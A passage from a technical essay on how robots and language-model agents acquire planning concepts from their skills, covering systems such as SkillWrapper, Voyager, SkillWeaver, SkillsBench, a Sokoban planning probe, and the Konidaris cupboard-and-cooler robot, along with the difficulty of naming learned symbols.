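| VisualPredicator | Goal predicates, partly written operators, training tasks | Foundation model writes programs | Step-by-step search |

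SkillWrapper describes its version without skill contrasts as the closest adaptation of Pix2Pred to its setting. That version had neither goal predicates nor training tasks, so its low scores don't show that Pix2Pred works badly under its own conditions.

### What language contributes and what skills contribute

In all five systems, a model trained largely on human language and images proposes concepts, and the robot's experience helps determine which ones are kept. The SkillWrapper experiments give some idea of how much the model and the experience each matter, but they don't fully separate their effects.

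The comparison without skill contrasts is the most relevant to the second part. Without them, the success rate on easy problems fell from 74% to 23%. The foundation model kept proposing predicates after it had enough, which gave it more statements to judge and filled the operators with unnecessary conditions. So its general knowledge wasn't enough to produce a good vocabulary for these skills. But this version replaced the whole invention procedure, apparently including the test that candidates have to pass, so we can't tell whether the contrasts led to better proposals or the test removed bad ones. A version that used the contrasts but accepted every proposal would help to answer this. There is also less evidence than there appears to be, since a score of 63.3% on ten impossible problems can't be an average of the five runs that the paper mentions, though it could be an average of three.

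Language also affects which skill outcomes the robot sees. When the robot chose skills at random, it solved 4% of the easy problems. When the foundation model proposed the sequences and the robot picked one without using the two scores, it solved 76%. Both versions used the same procedure to invent and test predicates. A robot exploring at random almost never has food on the stove and an empty hand at the same time, so its cooking skill never succeeds and it has no successes to compare with its failures. The sequences proposed by the foundation model draw on rough knowledge of how cooking works.

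No experiment in *SkillWrapper* keeps the contrasts but replaces the foundation model with a source of candidates that doesn't use language, such as the grammar of Silver and colleagues. UniPred's results are a partial substitute. Across five simulated and two real-robot domains, its success rates were two to four times as high as those of methods that rely on foundation models for their predicates, and it learned three to four times as fast as methods that use only data. This suggests that a language model's guesses mainly save time, while the robot's data make the predicates work. But the two figures measure different things against different methods, so they don't show which influence is larger.

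The choice of foundation model also matters. SkillWrapper compared GPT-5 with an open model, Qwen3-VL, on the same four pairs of runs. GPT-5 proposed the intended predicate much more reliably, although the two models were about equally good at judging existing predicates. Robots with the same skills and experience could therefore end up with different vocabularies.

People also shape the candidates through their instructions. SkillWrapper prompts the foundation model to propose predicates that describe what is visible and to avoid concepts such as "graspable" or "within reach". This keeps the predicates easy to judge from an image, but it also excludes the distinction that the robot in Stick Button needed.

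Even a perfect record of successes and failures may fit several concepts. The two-armed robot could pick up the knife from its original place but not from the table after dropping it. The learned operator requires the knife to be "in a container", while the expert's requires it to be "upright". Both predicates separate every success from every failure in that setting, because the knife was upright only when it was in the container. The robot would have to try a knife lying flat in a box, or one standing upright outside a container, to find out which concept its skill depends on.

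## Agents that plan in language or inside a neural network

When a foundation model proposes predicates, a symbolic planner still plans with them, and anyone can inspect the list of predicates it uses. Many agents have no such list. In some, a language model writes the plan directly, in sentences or program code. Others are neural networks that turn observations into actions, and any plan they make consists of numbers inside the network.

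The argument about feasibility doesn't depend on the form of the concepts, so it should also apply to agents that plan in language or inside a neural network. But it is harder to find out which distinctions these agents make and whether those distinctions come from their skills.

### Skills as programs

An early example comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*. Their agent plays Minecraft, and the language model GPT-4 writes its skills as short JavaScript programs. The agent repeats these steps:

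1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's situation, such as making a stone shovel.
2. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, writes a general suggestion for how to do it. The agent combines this with feedback from the game and converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It then retrieves the five stored skills whose descriptions have the most similar embeddings.
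3. GPT-4 receives the code of those five skills and writes a new program, which can call them.
4. The agent runs the program. GPT-4 revises it in response to error messages and feedback, such as a message that the agent needs two more planks. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.
5. If the program works, the agent stores it under a name such as craftStoneShovel, with a description by GPT-3.5 for later searches.

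The plan for a new task is therefore a program, and an old skill can appear in it as a single line. The library doesn't list preconditions and effects separately, but some programs check their own preconditions. One program for making a stone shovel counts the agent's sticks and makes more if there are too few. Because this check happens inside the skill, a plan that uses the skill doesn't have to mention sticks. The apple-moving robot could drop the concept "pregrasped" for the same reason, once a single skill covered both steps of the grasp.

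Most of this agent's concepts come from its prompt and from GPT-4, not from its skills. The prompt always describes the situation under the same headings, including inventory, nearby blocks, health and position, however many skills the agent has. GPT-4 adds information about Minecraft from its training, some of it wrong. For example, the agent occasionally set itself the task of making a copper sword, which the game didn't have. An agent that built its symbols only from the results of its own skills would have had no symbol for a copper sword.

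To test the library, Wang and colleagues put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks. The table shows the average number of rounds of prompting it needed, with the number of successful attempts in brackets:

| Task | With the library | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) |
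| Compass | 18 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) |

The library also helped AutoGPT, a different agent, which failed all 12 attempts by itself and succeeded in 4 with the stored skills. The individual figures are rough because each task was attempted only three times, but the results were consistently better with the library. They show that the library made the agent faster, but not whether the agent thought about the tasks in different terms.

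### Preconditions in plain English

*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system for websites, with skills that look more like operators. The agent explores each site for 160 rounds. A language model proposes short tasks, the agent attempts them, and the model judges from the screenshots and actions whether each attempt succeeded. The model then turns successful attempts into Python functions and tests them, making up suitable inputs where necessary. For a site about medicines, it wrote a function called identify_pill, which takes a pill's imprint and, optionally, its colour and shape.

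Each function comes with a description, a log of earlier uses and a note on the state the website must be in for the function to run without errors. When the agent receives a task, a selection step picks the relevant functions and removes any whose preconditions aren't met. The agent can then use the functions that pass alongside basic actions such as clicking and typing.

Some of the concepts here belong to particular skills, as an operator's preconditions do, but they are written in English, and no fixed test links them to what the agent senses. Zheng and colleagues compared agents with and without the whole library, so their results don't show how much the preconditions helped or how accurate they were.

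| Test | Model | Success without the library | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated websites | GPT-4o | 22.6% | 29.8% |
| Simulated websites | GPT-4o-mini | 9.2% | 14.1% |
| Four live websites | GPT-4o | 40.2% | 56.2% |

GPT-4o wrote the functions for both models, so the smaller one benefited from skills it hadn't learned itself. The live test had only 57 tasks, and the percentages correspond to about 23 successes without the library and 32 with it.

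Sometimes the agent had a suitable function but didn't recognise it. When asked to save a hamburger recipe, it overlooked a function that searched for recipes by cuisine, although searching for "hamburger" with it would have worked. The function's name referred to cuisine, while the task referred to a dish. A language-model agent has to allow for such differences each time it matches a task to its skills, whereas a symbolic planner works with exact matches.

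After enough exploration, the system began to write functions that called earlier ones. One of these functions applies several search filters by calling a function that closes a pop-up and then two more that narrow the results. A plan that uses the combined function can leave out the step of closing the pop-up, much as a plan for making a shovel can leave out the sticks.

### Skills as written instructions

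Coding agents now often use a looser kind of skill. In the Agent Skills format, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, a skill is a folder that contains a file of instructions called SKILL.md and may also contain scripts, templates and reference material. The file begins with a short description, which the agent can use to decide whether to load the rest. The harness, the program that connects the language model to its files and tools, makes the skills available.

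These skills differ from the ones a robot plans with because the language model still chooses each action after reading the instructions, and it may not follow them. A script in the folder is closer to a robot's skill, since it runs from start to finish once the agent calls it.

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much such skills help on 87 tasks, from analysing scientific data to office work. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, with and without skills that people had written and selected for that task. The task instructions never named a skill, so the agent had to find the skills itself. Automated checks decided whether the result was correct.

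Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was largest in the natural sciences, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics and operations research, at 9.7. Li and colleagues explain that models already know a lot about some fields and gain most where a task needs specialised procedures. They also point out that skills make the prompt longer. Since they did not compare skills with irrelevant text of the same length, some of the gain could come from the extra text rather than the procedures in it.

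Three of the combinations were also tested with the agent writing its own skills before starting a task. They scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. The agents sometimes failed to find the skills they had written, spent effort on writing that should have gone into the task, or followed wrong instructions that were stated confidently. The Minecraft and website agents also wrote their own skills, but they kept programs that had worked in practice. That may explain the difference, although the tasks and models also differed.

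Other groups have developed methods for improving skills automatically, but their results are hard to compare. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that its 87 tasks from *SkillsBench* include only 79 of the 86 that an earlier method used, and that some of those 79 have changed. There is also little evidence about agents that choose from a large collection of skills, as they do in everyday use. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes comparing such agents with agents given hand-picked skills and agents given none, but so far it reports only the experiment's design.

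### Higher success or different concepts

An agent can solve more tasks with a skill library without changing the concepts in its plans. It may simply make fewer programming errors, or save time by not working out the same steps again. The three main studies of these libraries measured the following:

| Study | Success or speed | Effect on plans |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Items found, tasks solved, rounds of prompting | Showed stored skills inside new programs, but did not compare concepts |
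| Zheng and colleagues | Tasks solved | Showed functions that combine earlier ones, but did not compare concepts |
| Li and colleagues | Tasks solved | Found changes of strategy in some runs, but did not compare concepts |

Li and colleagues found the changes of strategy when they compared runs with and without skills on the 13 tasks where skills lowered the average pass rate. A skill sometimes replaced a better approach that the agent would have used by default. In other cases, it prescribed a needlessly elaborate procedure or led the agent to software that it couldn't debug.

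They trace all three problems to skills that describe one correct procedure without specifying when it applies. They propose that each skill should include its limits, its expected cost and a simpler alternative. The limits would partly serve as an initiation set. The finding is good evidence that a skill can change what an agent decides to do, but an agent can switch methods and still describe the problem in the same terms.

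To test for a change in concepts, researchers could give one model the same tasks with two different skill libraries. The tasks would need to include pairs of situations that differ only in a detail that matters to a skill in one of the libraries. If the model's plans changed with that detail only when it had the skill, the skill would be responsible for the change.

Skills probably affect which concepts a language model uses more than which ones it has. A language model controlling the corridor robot would understand "just west of the door" before anyone added the docking skill, but would have no reason to put the phrase in a plan. Once the skill was added, the model would need to consider whether the robot was just west of the door to predict whether docking would work.

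A language-model agent could also manage for a while without knowing all of a skill's preconditions. Such agents often act, read the error message and try again, so they can discover a missing precondition by failing, as the Stick Button robot did in simulation. A failed attempt on a website or in Minecraft may do little harm, but some mistakes can't be undone.

### Reading a plan inside a Sokoban player

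Neural networks that choose actions directly don't output their plans in words, so researchers have to look for plans inside the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Boxes can get stuck permanently, so planning ahead helps.

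The agent learned by reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the game's rules or a planning algorithm. Its network has three layers. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move.

The researchers guessed that the agent would plan with two concepts, each of which applies to a single square:

- The direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
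- The direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Both can take the values up, down, left, right and never. The researchers found the correct values by watching what the agent did in the rest of the game. They then trained linear probes, very simple classifiers, to predict these values from the network's numbers. For each value k, a probe computes the score

wₖ · g,

where g is the list of 32 numbers for one square and wₖ is a list of weights that the probe has learned. It then picks the value with the highest score. A probe this simple can't work out a Sokoban plan by itself, so if it predicts the agent's future moves well, the information must already be in the network. Probes that received the board instead of the network's numbers did far worse.

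Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of arrows. The arrows usually trace connected routes from boxes to targets, although many maps contain mistakes. In some examples, routes grow forward from a box or backward from a target, and the agent abandons a route that turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the maps became more accurate as it kept computing.

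A probe can find information that the agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the numbers. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then replaced g with g + wₖ at selected squares, adding the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. As a comparison, they added random weights of similar size. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, over 200 levels of each type:

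| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | With random weights | Agent pushes a box the long way | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent uses these concepts to choose its moves. The effects of the random weights varied widely, but the learned weights worked much more often in every case.

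The concepts are tied to actions by definition, since each one describes what the agent is going to do. Symbols such as "door closed" instead describe the world and help determine whether a skill will work. The agent presumably also registers which pushes are possible, because it drops blocked routes, but these two probes don't show how. They can only confirm concepts that the researchers thought of in advance.

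In the main experiments, the agent always had the same four moves, each lasting one step, so Bush and colleagues didn't test whether different actions would lead to different concepts. A further experiment could test this by training the same kind of network on a version of Sokoban in which the player can also pull boxes. Pulling, unlike pushing, requires a free square behind the player, so keeping track of that square would help the network in a new way.

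### Finding abstract actions in a sequence model

A network can also learn units of behaviour longer than a single move. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for such units in autoregressive models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it, as large language models do with text. The sequences in this study were the observations and actions of expert agents that visited coloured squares in a particular order.

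The two worlds were a small grid with eight colours and an area with four colours containing a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". The data didn't include the experts' goals, but to predict an expert's next move well, a model has to infer roughly where the expert is heading.

Probes detected information about the expert's current subgoal in the grid model. Their accuracy at picking the right subgoal out of four rose from about 30% to 50% around the middle of the network. Perfect accuracy isn't possible because, at the start of a route, the model often has too little evidence to tell where the expert is going.

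Next, the researchers tried to control the model. They changed the numbers e in a middle layer by the rule

e ← e + U e,

where U is a table of weights that they trained for one subgoal. Switching between these tables in the right order made the model complete longer tasks than any in its training data, with a high success rate.

At this stage, people still had to label the subgoals. To remove the labels, the researchers froze the model and trained a second network, the metacontroller, to produce the tables. It summarises each one as a short code z, and updates the code at each time step t by the rule

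zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁.

Here z̃ₜ is a newly proposed code and βₜ is a number between 0 and 1. The metacontroller keeps the old code when βₜ is near 0 and switches to the new one when βₜ is near 1. During training, the metacontroller received the whole sequence, including future steps, and was trained to improve the model's predictions while keeping its codes simple.

After training, βₜ stayed near 0 for long stretches and jumped to nearly 1 when the expert's subgoal changed, even though training used no labels for when to switch. It therefore does the same job as an option's termination condition. Each code corresponds to a behaviour such as "go to blue", which continues until the next switch.

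These behaviours greatly helped the agent learn new tasks that gave a reward only for completing the whole sequence of colours. Random attempts by the original model succeeded about once in a million. Standard reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model one action at a time, hadn't learned the tasks after a million attempts. When the agent learned to choose among codes instead, it reached a high success rate in both worlds.

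Two variations help to explain why. A version that had to pick a new code at every time step started fairly well but didn't improve. Another version, which trained both networks together instead of freezing the first, usually learned to switch only once, at the very beginning, and also failed at the new tasks. The longer units were therefore essential, and they emerged only when the model had first learned to predict the experts.

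The individual codes were less reliable than these results may suggest. When the researchers forced a code for a particular colour on the ant partway through a run, the ant reached that colour 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the code. For a pair of colours that never followed each other in the training data, the success rate rose from 10% to 24%. The researchers had collected the codes by random sampling, which probably made them less precise.

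Kobayashi and colleagues use "abstract action" and "subgoal" interchangeably, so their concepts are tied to actions as closely as those in Sokoban. But they found mostly skills. The metacontroller doesn't learn a separate description of where each skill works or what else it changes, and the agent picks the next code without explicitly predicting its result. By Konidaris's argument, an agent would still need such descriptions to plan several skills ahead.

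The researchers tested whether the model's abstract actions survived changes in the training data by adding random moves to the demonstrations. They did not change the experts' skills, but the difference between their two worlds gives a hint of what might happen if the skills did change. In the grid, the experts always visited the colours in fixed pairs, and the metacontroller treated each pair as one unit. In the ant's world, the colours had no fixed pairs, and the metacontroller treated each colour as a unit. The units follow the experts' habits in both cases, but the worlds and the networks were different too.

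A direct test would keep the grid and the network the same and have the experts pair the colours differently. If the metacontroller then switched at the ends of the new pairs, only the change in the experts' behaviour could explain it. It would also help to check whether the model had started to track different features of the grid, because new units of behaviour don't necessarily require new concepts for describing the world.

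## What a learned symbol means to a human reader

A reader can't know what a name such as "symbol3" means until someone works out which situations the symbol covers. Konidaris and colleagues did this for the symbols in their 2018 experiment with a mobile robot. They also printed all the operators, so readers can compare the code with the explanations.

### The cupboard and the cooler

The robot, named Anathema Device, had a wheeled base, two arms and a depth camera, which measures how far away things are. It worked in a room with a cupboard, a cooler and a green water bottle, and its task was to move the bottle from one container to the other. A switch controlled a light inside the cupboard. When the light was on, it was so bright that the robot couldn't detect anything in the cupboard.

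The researchers gave the robot ten skills: driving to the cupboard or the cooler, opening and closing each of them, turning the switch on and off, and picking up and putting down the bottle. Nobody wrote down the rules for combining these skills, but the room and the robot's body imposed some:

- The robot can't open or close a container while it is holding the bottle.
- An open cupboard door blocks the switch.
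- The robot can take the bottle out of the cupboard, or put it in, only when the light is off.

The robot learned from 167 skill executions, which the researchers chose by hand to cover the possibilities evenly. Its state consisted of 30 numbers. Three gave its position and heading in the room, and twelve gave the angles of its arm joints. The other fifteen came from camera data, which formed a three-dimensional grid of filled and empty cells around each container. The researchers compressed the cupboard's grid to ten numbers and the cooler's to five. For places outside the camera's view, such as the inside of a closed cupboard, the software used what the camera had last recorded there.

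The procedure for building symbols was the same as in the Treasure Game, with an added step to select the variables that mattered for each skill. It produced 12 operators. Eight skills had one operator each, while picking up and putting down had two each because they work differently at the cupboard and the cooler.

The researchers then set two tasks, and the planner mGPT solved them in 5 and 4 milliseconds. In the first, the robot starts at the cooler, which contains the bottle. Both containers are closed and the light is on. The robot carried out this plan:

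1. Open the cooler, but leave the bottle inside.
2. Drive to the cupboard, turn off the light, and open the cupboard.
3. Return to the cooler and pick up the bottle.
4. Take the bottle to the cupboard and put it inside.
5. Close both containers.

The robot has to prepare the cupboard first because it can't open the door with the bottle in its hand, and it has to turn off the light before opening the cupboard because the open door blocks the switch. In the second task, the bottle is in the cupboard and the robot starts there. It first drives away to open the cooler, then comes back, turns off the light, opens the cupboard and moves the bottle. Finally, it closes both containers and turns the light back on.

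Planning took milliseconds, but processing the camera data before a decision took up to 45 seconds. Konidaris and colleagues show the robot carrying out both plans but don't give a success rate over repeated attempts.

### Reading one operator

The operator for taking the bottle out of the cupboard, pick_up2, has five preconditions. In the code they are only numbers. The researchers drew a picture for each symbol, and those pictures, together with some knowledge of the room, give the following reading:

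| Precondition | What the picture shows | What it means in this room |
|---|---|---|
| symbol1 | robot in front of the cupboard | the robot is at the cupboard |
| symbol3 | both arms in their stowed position | the robot's hands are empty |
| symbol5 | cupboard with its door open | the robot can reach inside |
| symbol6 | switch pointing up | the light is off, so the robot can detect the bottle |
| symbol11 | cooler with nothing in it | the bottle is in the cupboard |

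With 94% probability, the skill makes symbol2 true and symbol3 false, which means the robot is now holding the bottle. Otherwise, nothing changes.

The last row is the strangest because it mentions the cooler, which seems unrelated to taking a bottle out of a cupboard. The bottle can be in only three places, so if it isn't in the cooler or in the robot's hand, it must be in the cupboard. The robot has no symbol for "bottle in the cupboard", which Konidaris and colleagues explain would be redundant.

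It is redundant for the planner, but leaving it out could easily mislead a person who has to give the robot a goal. Suppose someone wants the bottle in the cupboard, looks at the table above and enters symbol11 as the only goal. The robot could satisfy this by opening the cooler, picking up the bottle and stopping there. The researchers' goal for the first task rules this out by also including symbol3.

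The reading would also change if the room changed. If the robot learned to put the bottle on a table, all five of the skill's preconditions could be true while the bottle stood there, but the skill would fail.

### A number instead of a name

Symbol5 is linked to an open cupboard only through a probability distribution over some of the 30 numbers. To make a picture of a symbol, the researchers drew 200 samples from its distribution, turned each back into an image and averaged the images. The picture looks solid where most of the samples match and faint where they vary.

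A symbol restricts only some of the variables, so the software had to fill in plausible values for the others. The picture of symbol5 therefore includes the switch and the inside of the cupboard, although neither affects whether symbol5 is true. It also includes traces of a closed door, caused by imperfect learning. A reader has to work out which parts of the picture matter.

The skill names make the learned symbols much easier for a reader to understand. For example, the operator for the skill named "open cupboard" makes symbol5 true, so a reader can guess what symbol5 means without a picture. This works only because people named the skills in English.

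Even people who know the system well can mix up the symbols' numbers. In their explanation of picking up and putting down, Konidaris and colleagues once write "symbol3" where the code has symbol2, which has the opposite meaning, and they also make the reverse mistake once.

### The arm instead of the bottle

A person would say that symbol2 and symbol3 differ in whether the robot is holding the bottle, but the robot's symbols describe the position of its arms. Its skills all end by stowing the arms, except that an arm holding something stays raised so that it doesn't bump into things. So in the robot's records, whenever the arms were stowed, the hands were empty.

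Konidaris and colleagues label symbol3 "arm stowed" in the task files and "no object in gripper" beside one of the operators. The difference doesn't matter for the two tasks they tested.

If the bottle slipped out of the robot's hand on the way to the cupboard, symbol2 would still fit, because the arm would still be raised and the twelve joint angles cover the arms but not the fingers. Someone who read symbol2 as "holding the bottle" would wrongly believe that the robot still had it. Symbol2 could also fit if an engineer raised the robot's empty arm to clean underneath it.

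A programmer also chose the stowed position. If the skills had left the arms in the same position whether or not the robot was holding something, the joint angles couldn't have stood in for "holding". The robot would have needed other evidence, such as camera data.

### A switch that moved only in the data

According to the operator for driving to the cupboard, there is a 4% chance that the light switch will flip from down to up on the way. Konidaris and colleagues trace this to a single run in which compressing the camera data made the switch appear to have moved. Several other operators also include unexpected outcomes, and only some of those outcomes really happened:

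| Skill | Unexpected outcome | Probability in the operator | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the cooler | cooler stays closed | 7.7% | real: the lid bounced shut in one of 13 runs |
| Drive to the cupboard | switch flips up | 4.2% | compression error in one run |
| Turn the switch off | switch doesn't move | 9.1%, if the skill can start | compression error in one run |
| Close the cupboard | switch flips down | 23.5% | none given |

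Nothing in the code distinguishes the real failure from the false ones. A reader who knows about robots might guess that driving across a room doesn't flip a switch, but would find it quite believable that a switch sometimes fails to move.

The last row is harder to judge. The open door hides the switch, so after closing the door, the robot compares a remembered view of the switch with a new one, and a mismatch could look like movement. Or the door may sometimes have knocked the switch. The operators alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

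These errors also affect what the planner expects. The first task has to end with the cupboard closed and the light off. In the learned model, closing the cupboard has about a one-in-four chance of turning on the light, so the planner has to allow for switching it off again. The robot checks its situation and replans after every skill, so the false prediction probably does little harm. But someone who used the operators to learn how the room works would wrongly conclude that closing the cupboard can turn on the light.

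### Adding names afterwards

One remedy is to let the robot learn its symbols first and then have a person or a language model name them. The comments in the researchers' task files, such as "cupboard closed", are names of this kind.

Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, tested whether language models can name learned symbols. They worked with logic rules and no robot. Programs that learn such rules sometimes invent a predicate and give it a placeholder name such as "inv". For example, a program might learn that A is a grandparent of B if inv(A, C) and inv(C, B) are true. If the program defines inv(A, B) as true when A is the mother or father of B, a person can see that "inv" means "parent".

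The researchers mostly wrote their own rules and replaced some of the names with placeholders. They asked each of seven models to suggest three names and then pick the best one. All seven found a correct name for a rule about two people who wrote the same paper. On a set of family relationships with five missing names, three models got every name right and one missed a single name, but the three smallest did badly, with two of them getting none right. Only two models recognised the rules for the greatest common divisor and the least common multiple. Most of these tests date from early 2025, so current models would probably do better.

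Only someone who understands a concept can check a name suggested for it, and better models may not solve that problem. In one set of chemistry rules, 24 predicates needed names. Some suggestions resembled the originals, but Gentili and colleagues couldn't tell whether the suggested names were meaningful and concluded that a chemist would have to decide.

A plausible name can also be slightly wrong. In another test, a learning program invented a predicate for two places joined directly by a road or a one-way street. Two models named it "is connected", and the researchers accepted this as appropriate. But many readers would also call two places connected when the route between them has several steps, which the rules already covered with a separate predicate, "reachable". "Connected" also suggests you can travel both ways, which isn't true of a one-way street.

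The models had an easier task than naming a robot's symbols, because each placeholder appeared in rules full of ordinary words such as "mother" and "road". The robot's operators contain only numbered symbols and skill names. From these, a language model could infer that symbol3 becomes false when the robot picks up an object and true when it puts the object down, and would probably suggest "hand empty". That name describes what symbol3 does in the plans, while "arms stowed" describes what the robot checks. Anyone who names symbols has to choose between these two kinds of description, and a name based on what a symbol does in the plans can be wrong in situations the robot hasn't met.

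Long before robots learned their own symbols, Drew McDermott, who later led the work on PDDL, criticised researchers who were misled by the names in their own programs (*Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, 1976). His best-known example, described in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), is a programmer who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott advised calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it understands something. *Truly Part of You* (Read the Sequences) quotes a similar test, in which the programmer replaces the names in key places and checks whether he "still admires his system".

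The robot's symbols pass this test because the planner finds good plans using only their numbers. Once someone names the symbols, readers may wrongly assume that the robot knows everything the names imply.

### Choosing the name first

*SkillWrapper* reverses the order. A foundation model first writes a label and a one-sentence definition for each predicate, then uses them to judge images.

This removes some of the difficulties with symbol3. The predicate "holding" is defined by whether the gripper is visibly grasping the object, as a reader would expect. *SkillWrapper* argues that non-experts couldn't read the symbols from earlier methods such as the 2018 procedure, and that people often had to inspect the underlying states before specifying a task. Its only evidence that its own predicates are readable is the labels themselves, and it includes no experiment with readers.

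Names do make certain mistakes easier to spot. One operator learned in the simulated kitchen describes placing food on an empty station, a category that includes the stove and the cutting board. One of its effects is that the food is on the stove. The operator doesn't require the station to be the stove, so according to it, putting a patty on the cutting board also puts it on the stove. With names, a reader can see immediately that something is missing. If the effect were labeled "symbol9" instead, the mistake would be as hard to find as the false switch movements.

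But a predicate's wording now affects the robot as well as the reader. The expert who wrote predicates to compare with the learned ones defined a clean plate as one that is "cleaned after wiping", which a model can't check from a single image. The learned version depends on whether food traces are visible on the plate. *SkillWrapper* suggests that foundation models may judge definitions they wrote themselves more accurately than an expert's, which might explain why the expert's operators did worse on one of the real robots. The paper doesn't test this separately.

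The labels can also make the robot seem to track more distinct things than it does. The two-armed robot learned both "in left gripper" and "held by robot" for the jar, although it could pick up the jar only with its left arm. The system doesn't filter out synonyms or opposites. A reader may look for a nonexistent difference between the two predicates, and the extra predicate adds another possible source of contradictions in the model.

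### How often the labels are right

When the words define the test, the main risk is that the model applies them wrongly. The *SkillWrapper* researchers checked GPT-5's judgements against the images by hand. They counted a predicate as correct for an image only if the model had judged it correctly for every object or combination of objects it could apply to. They then repeated the check with different viewpoints, lighting and objects. The averages below give every predicate equal weight, and those after the first row are calculated from the published figures for each predicate:

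| Images | Single arm: average | Single arm: worst predicate | Two arms: average | Two arms: worst predicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiments | 86.7% | gripper empty, holding: 60% | 98.5% | coated: 88.3% |
| First viewpoint | 100% | none | 100% | none |
| Second viewpoint | 91.7% | gripper empty, holding: 80% | 99.4% | utensil on table: 93.3% |
| First lighting condition | 96.1% | gripper empty, holding: 90% | 100% | none |
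| Second lighting condition | 96.4% | gripper empty, holding: 90% | 93.3% | in container: 73.3% |
| Different objects | 92.2% | stacked on: 73.3% | 100% | none |

The worst cases are more informative than the averages. On the single-arm robot, the average was 86.7%, but "gripper empty" and "holding" caused all the planning failures. On the two-armed robot, most of the failures came from "coated", which means there is peanut butter on the knife. The percentages for the variations are rough because the researchers used only about five arrangements per condition.

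The clearest words were sometimes the least reliable. Every reader understands "holding", but the model often got it wrong for the sponge, possibly because of the sponge's colour. Symbol3 on the 2018 robot is harder to interpret because its connection with holding is indirect, but it depends on joint angles, which a robot can usually measure well whatever the object's colour. Konidaris and colleagues don't report how often their symbols matched the true situation, so we can't directly compare the reliability of the two.

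A label also doesn't guarantee the same test every time. In a small comparison on the single-arm robot, Qwen3-VL judged "gripper empty" correctly in all the images and "plate is dirty" in 80%, while GPT-5 scored 60% and 100%. Replacing one model with the other would change which situations count as "gripper empty", although the operators would look the same to a reader. The researchers also found that GPT-5 was much less accurate when it had to answer in a fixed format, so they let it answer freely and then summarise. With the different objects, it sometimes mistook a small plate for a saucer and so misjudged "stacked on", which applies only to plates.

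People can check both kinds of name by setting up situations where the name's ordinary meaning and the robot's test might differ. For symbol3, someone could raise the robot's empty arm, or take the bottle out of its hand halfway across the room. For "holding", they could give the robot objects of many colours against many backgrounds. If the robot gets these cases wrong, people can change the name to fit the test, for example to "arms stowed", or improve the test until it fits the name.

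## Whether people can follow and predict such plans

Even if every name in a plan is accurate, a person may not understand the plan well enough to rely on it. Take the plan in which the mobile robot moves a bottle from the cooler to the cupboard. A person might do four things with it:

- Read the steps: the robot will open the cooler, drive to the cupboard, turn off the light, and so on.
- Explain a step: the robot opens the cupboard before fetching the bottle because it can't open the door with the bottle in its hand.
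- Predict a new case: if the light is already off, the robot will leave the switch alone.
- Notice an error: a plan that opens the cupboard before turning off the light will fail, because the open door blocks the switch.

A person can read a plan with only the list of steps. To explain a step or find an error, they also need the operators or some knowledge of the room. To predict a new plan, they may also need to know how the planner chooses between plans that would both work.

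### Answers in the user's own concepts

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) deals with agents whose model of the world, such as a neural network, is unreadable to people. A person looks at the agent's plan and proposes a different one. The system then explains what is wrong with the proposal, using concepts people have supplied.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the agent plans to jump over a skull on its way to a key, and the person asks why it doesn't just walk left. The system tries that move in the agent's own model, where it fails, and answers that moving left requires "no skull on the left", which is false at that point. If a proposal would work but cost more, the system explains the cost in the same way, such as by stating that attacking costs at least 500 when there is a skull on the left.

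The system finds a missing precondition as follows:

1. It trains a classifier to recognise each concept, using examples of states with and without it. It also adds the opposite of each concept.
2. It lists the concepts that are false in the state where the proposal fails.
3. It takes random walks from states in the two plans and collects nearby states in which the same action works.
4. It crosses off any concept that is false in one of those states, since the action evidently doesn't need it.
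5. If no concepts are left, it reports that the vocabulary is too small to explain the failure.

*SkillWrapper* also finds preconditions by keeping what successful runs have in common. In the system discussed here, though, people choose the concepts in advance, and the system gives only one missing precondition because people tend to prefer short explanations.

Since classifiers make mistakes, the full version works with probabilities. Suppose a concept is true in a state where the action works. Leaving classifier errors aside, the probability that the concept is a precondition rises from q to

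q ÷ (q + (1 − q) × p),

where p is how often the concept is true in general. Starting from 50%, one such state raises the probability to 91% for a concept that is true in a tenth of all states, but only to 53% for one that is true in nine tenths. "No skull on the left" is true almost everywhere, so the system's confidence in explanations of this kind stayed only slightly above 50%. It still found the right explanation in every test, because it had ruled out the alternatives.

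### How students used the explanations

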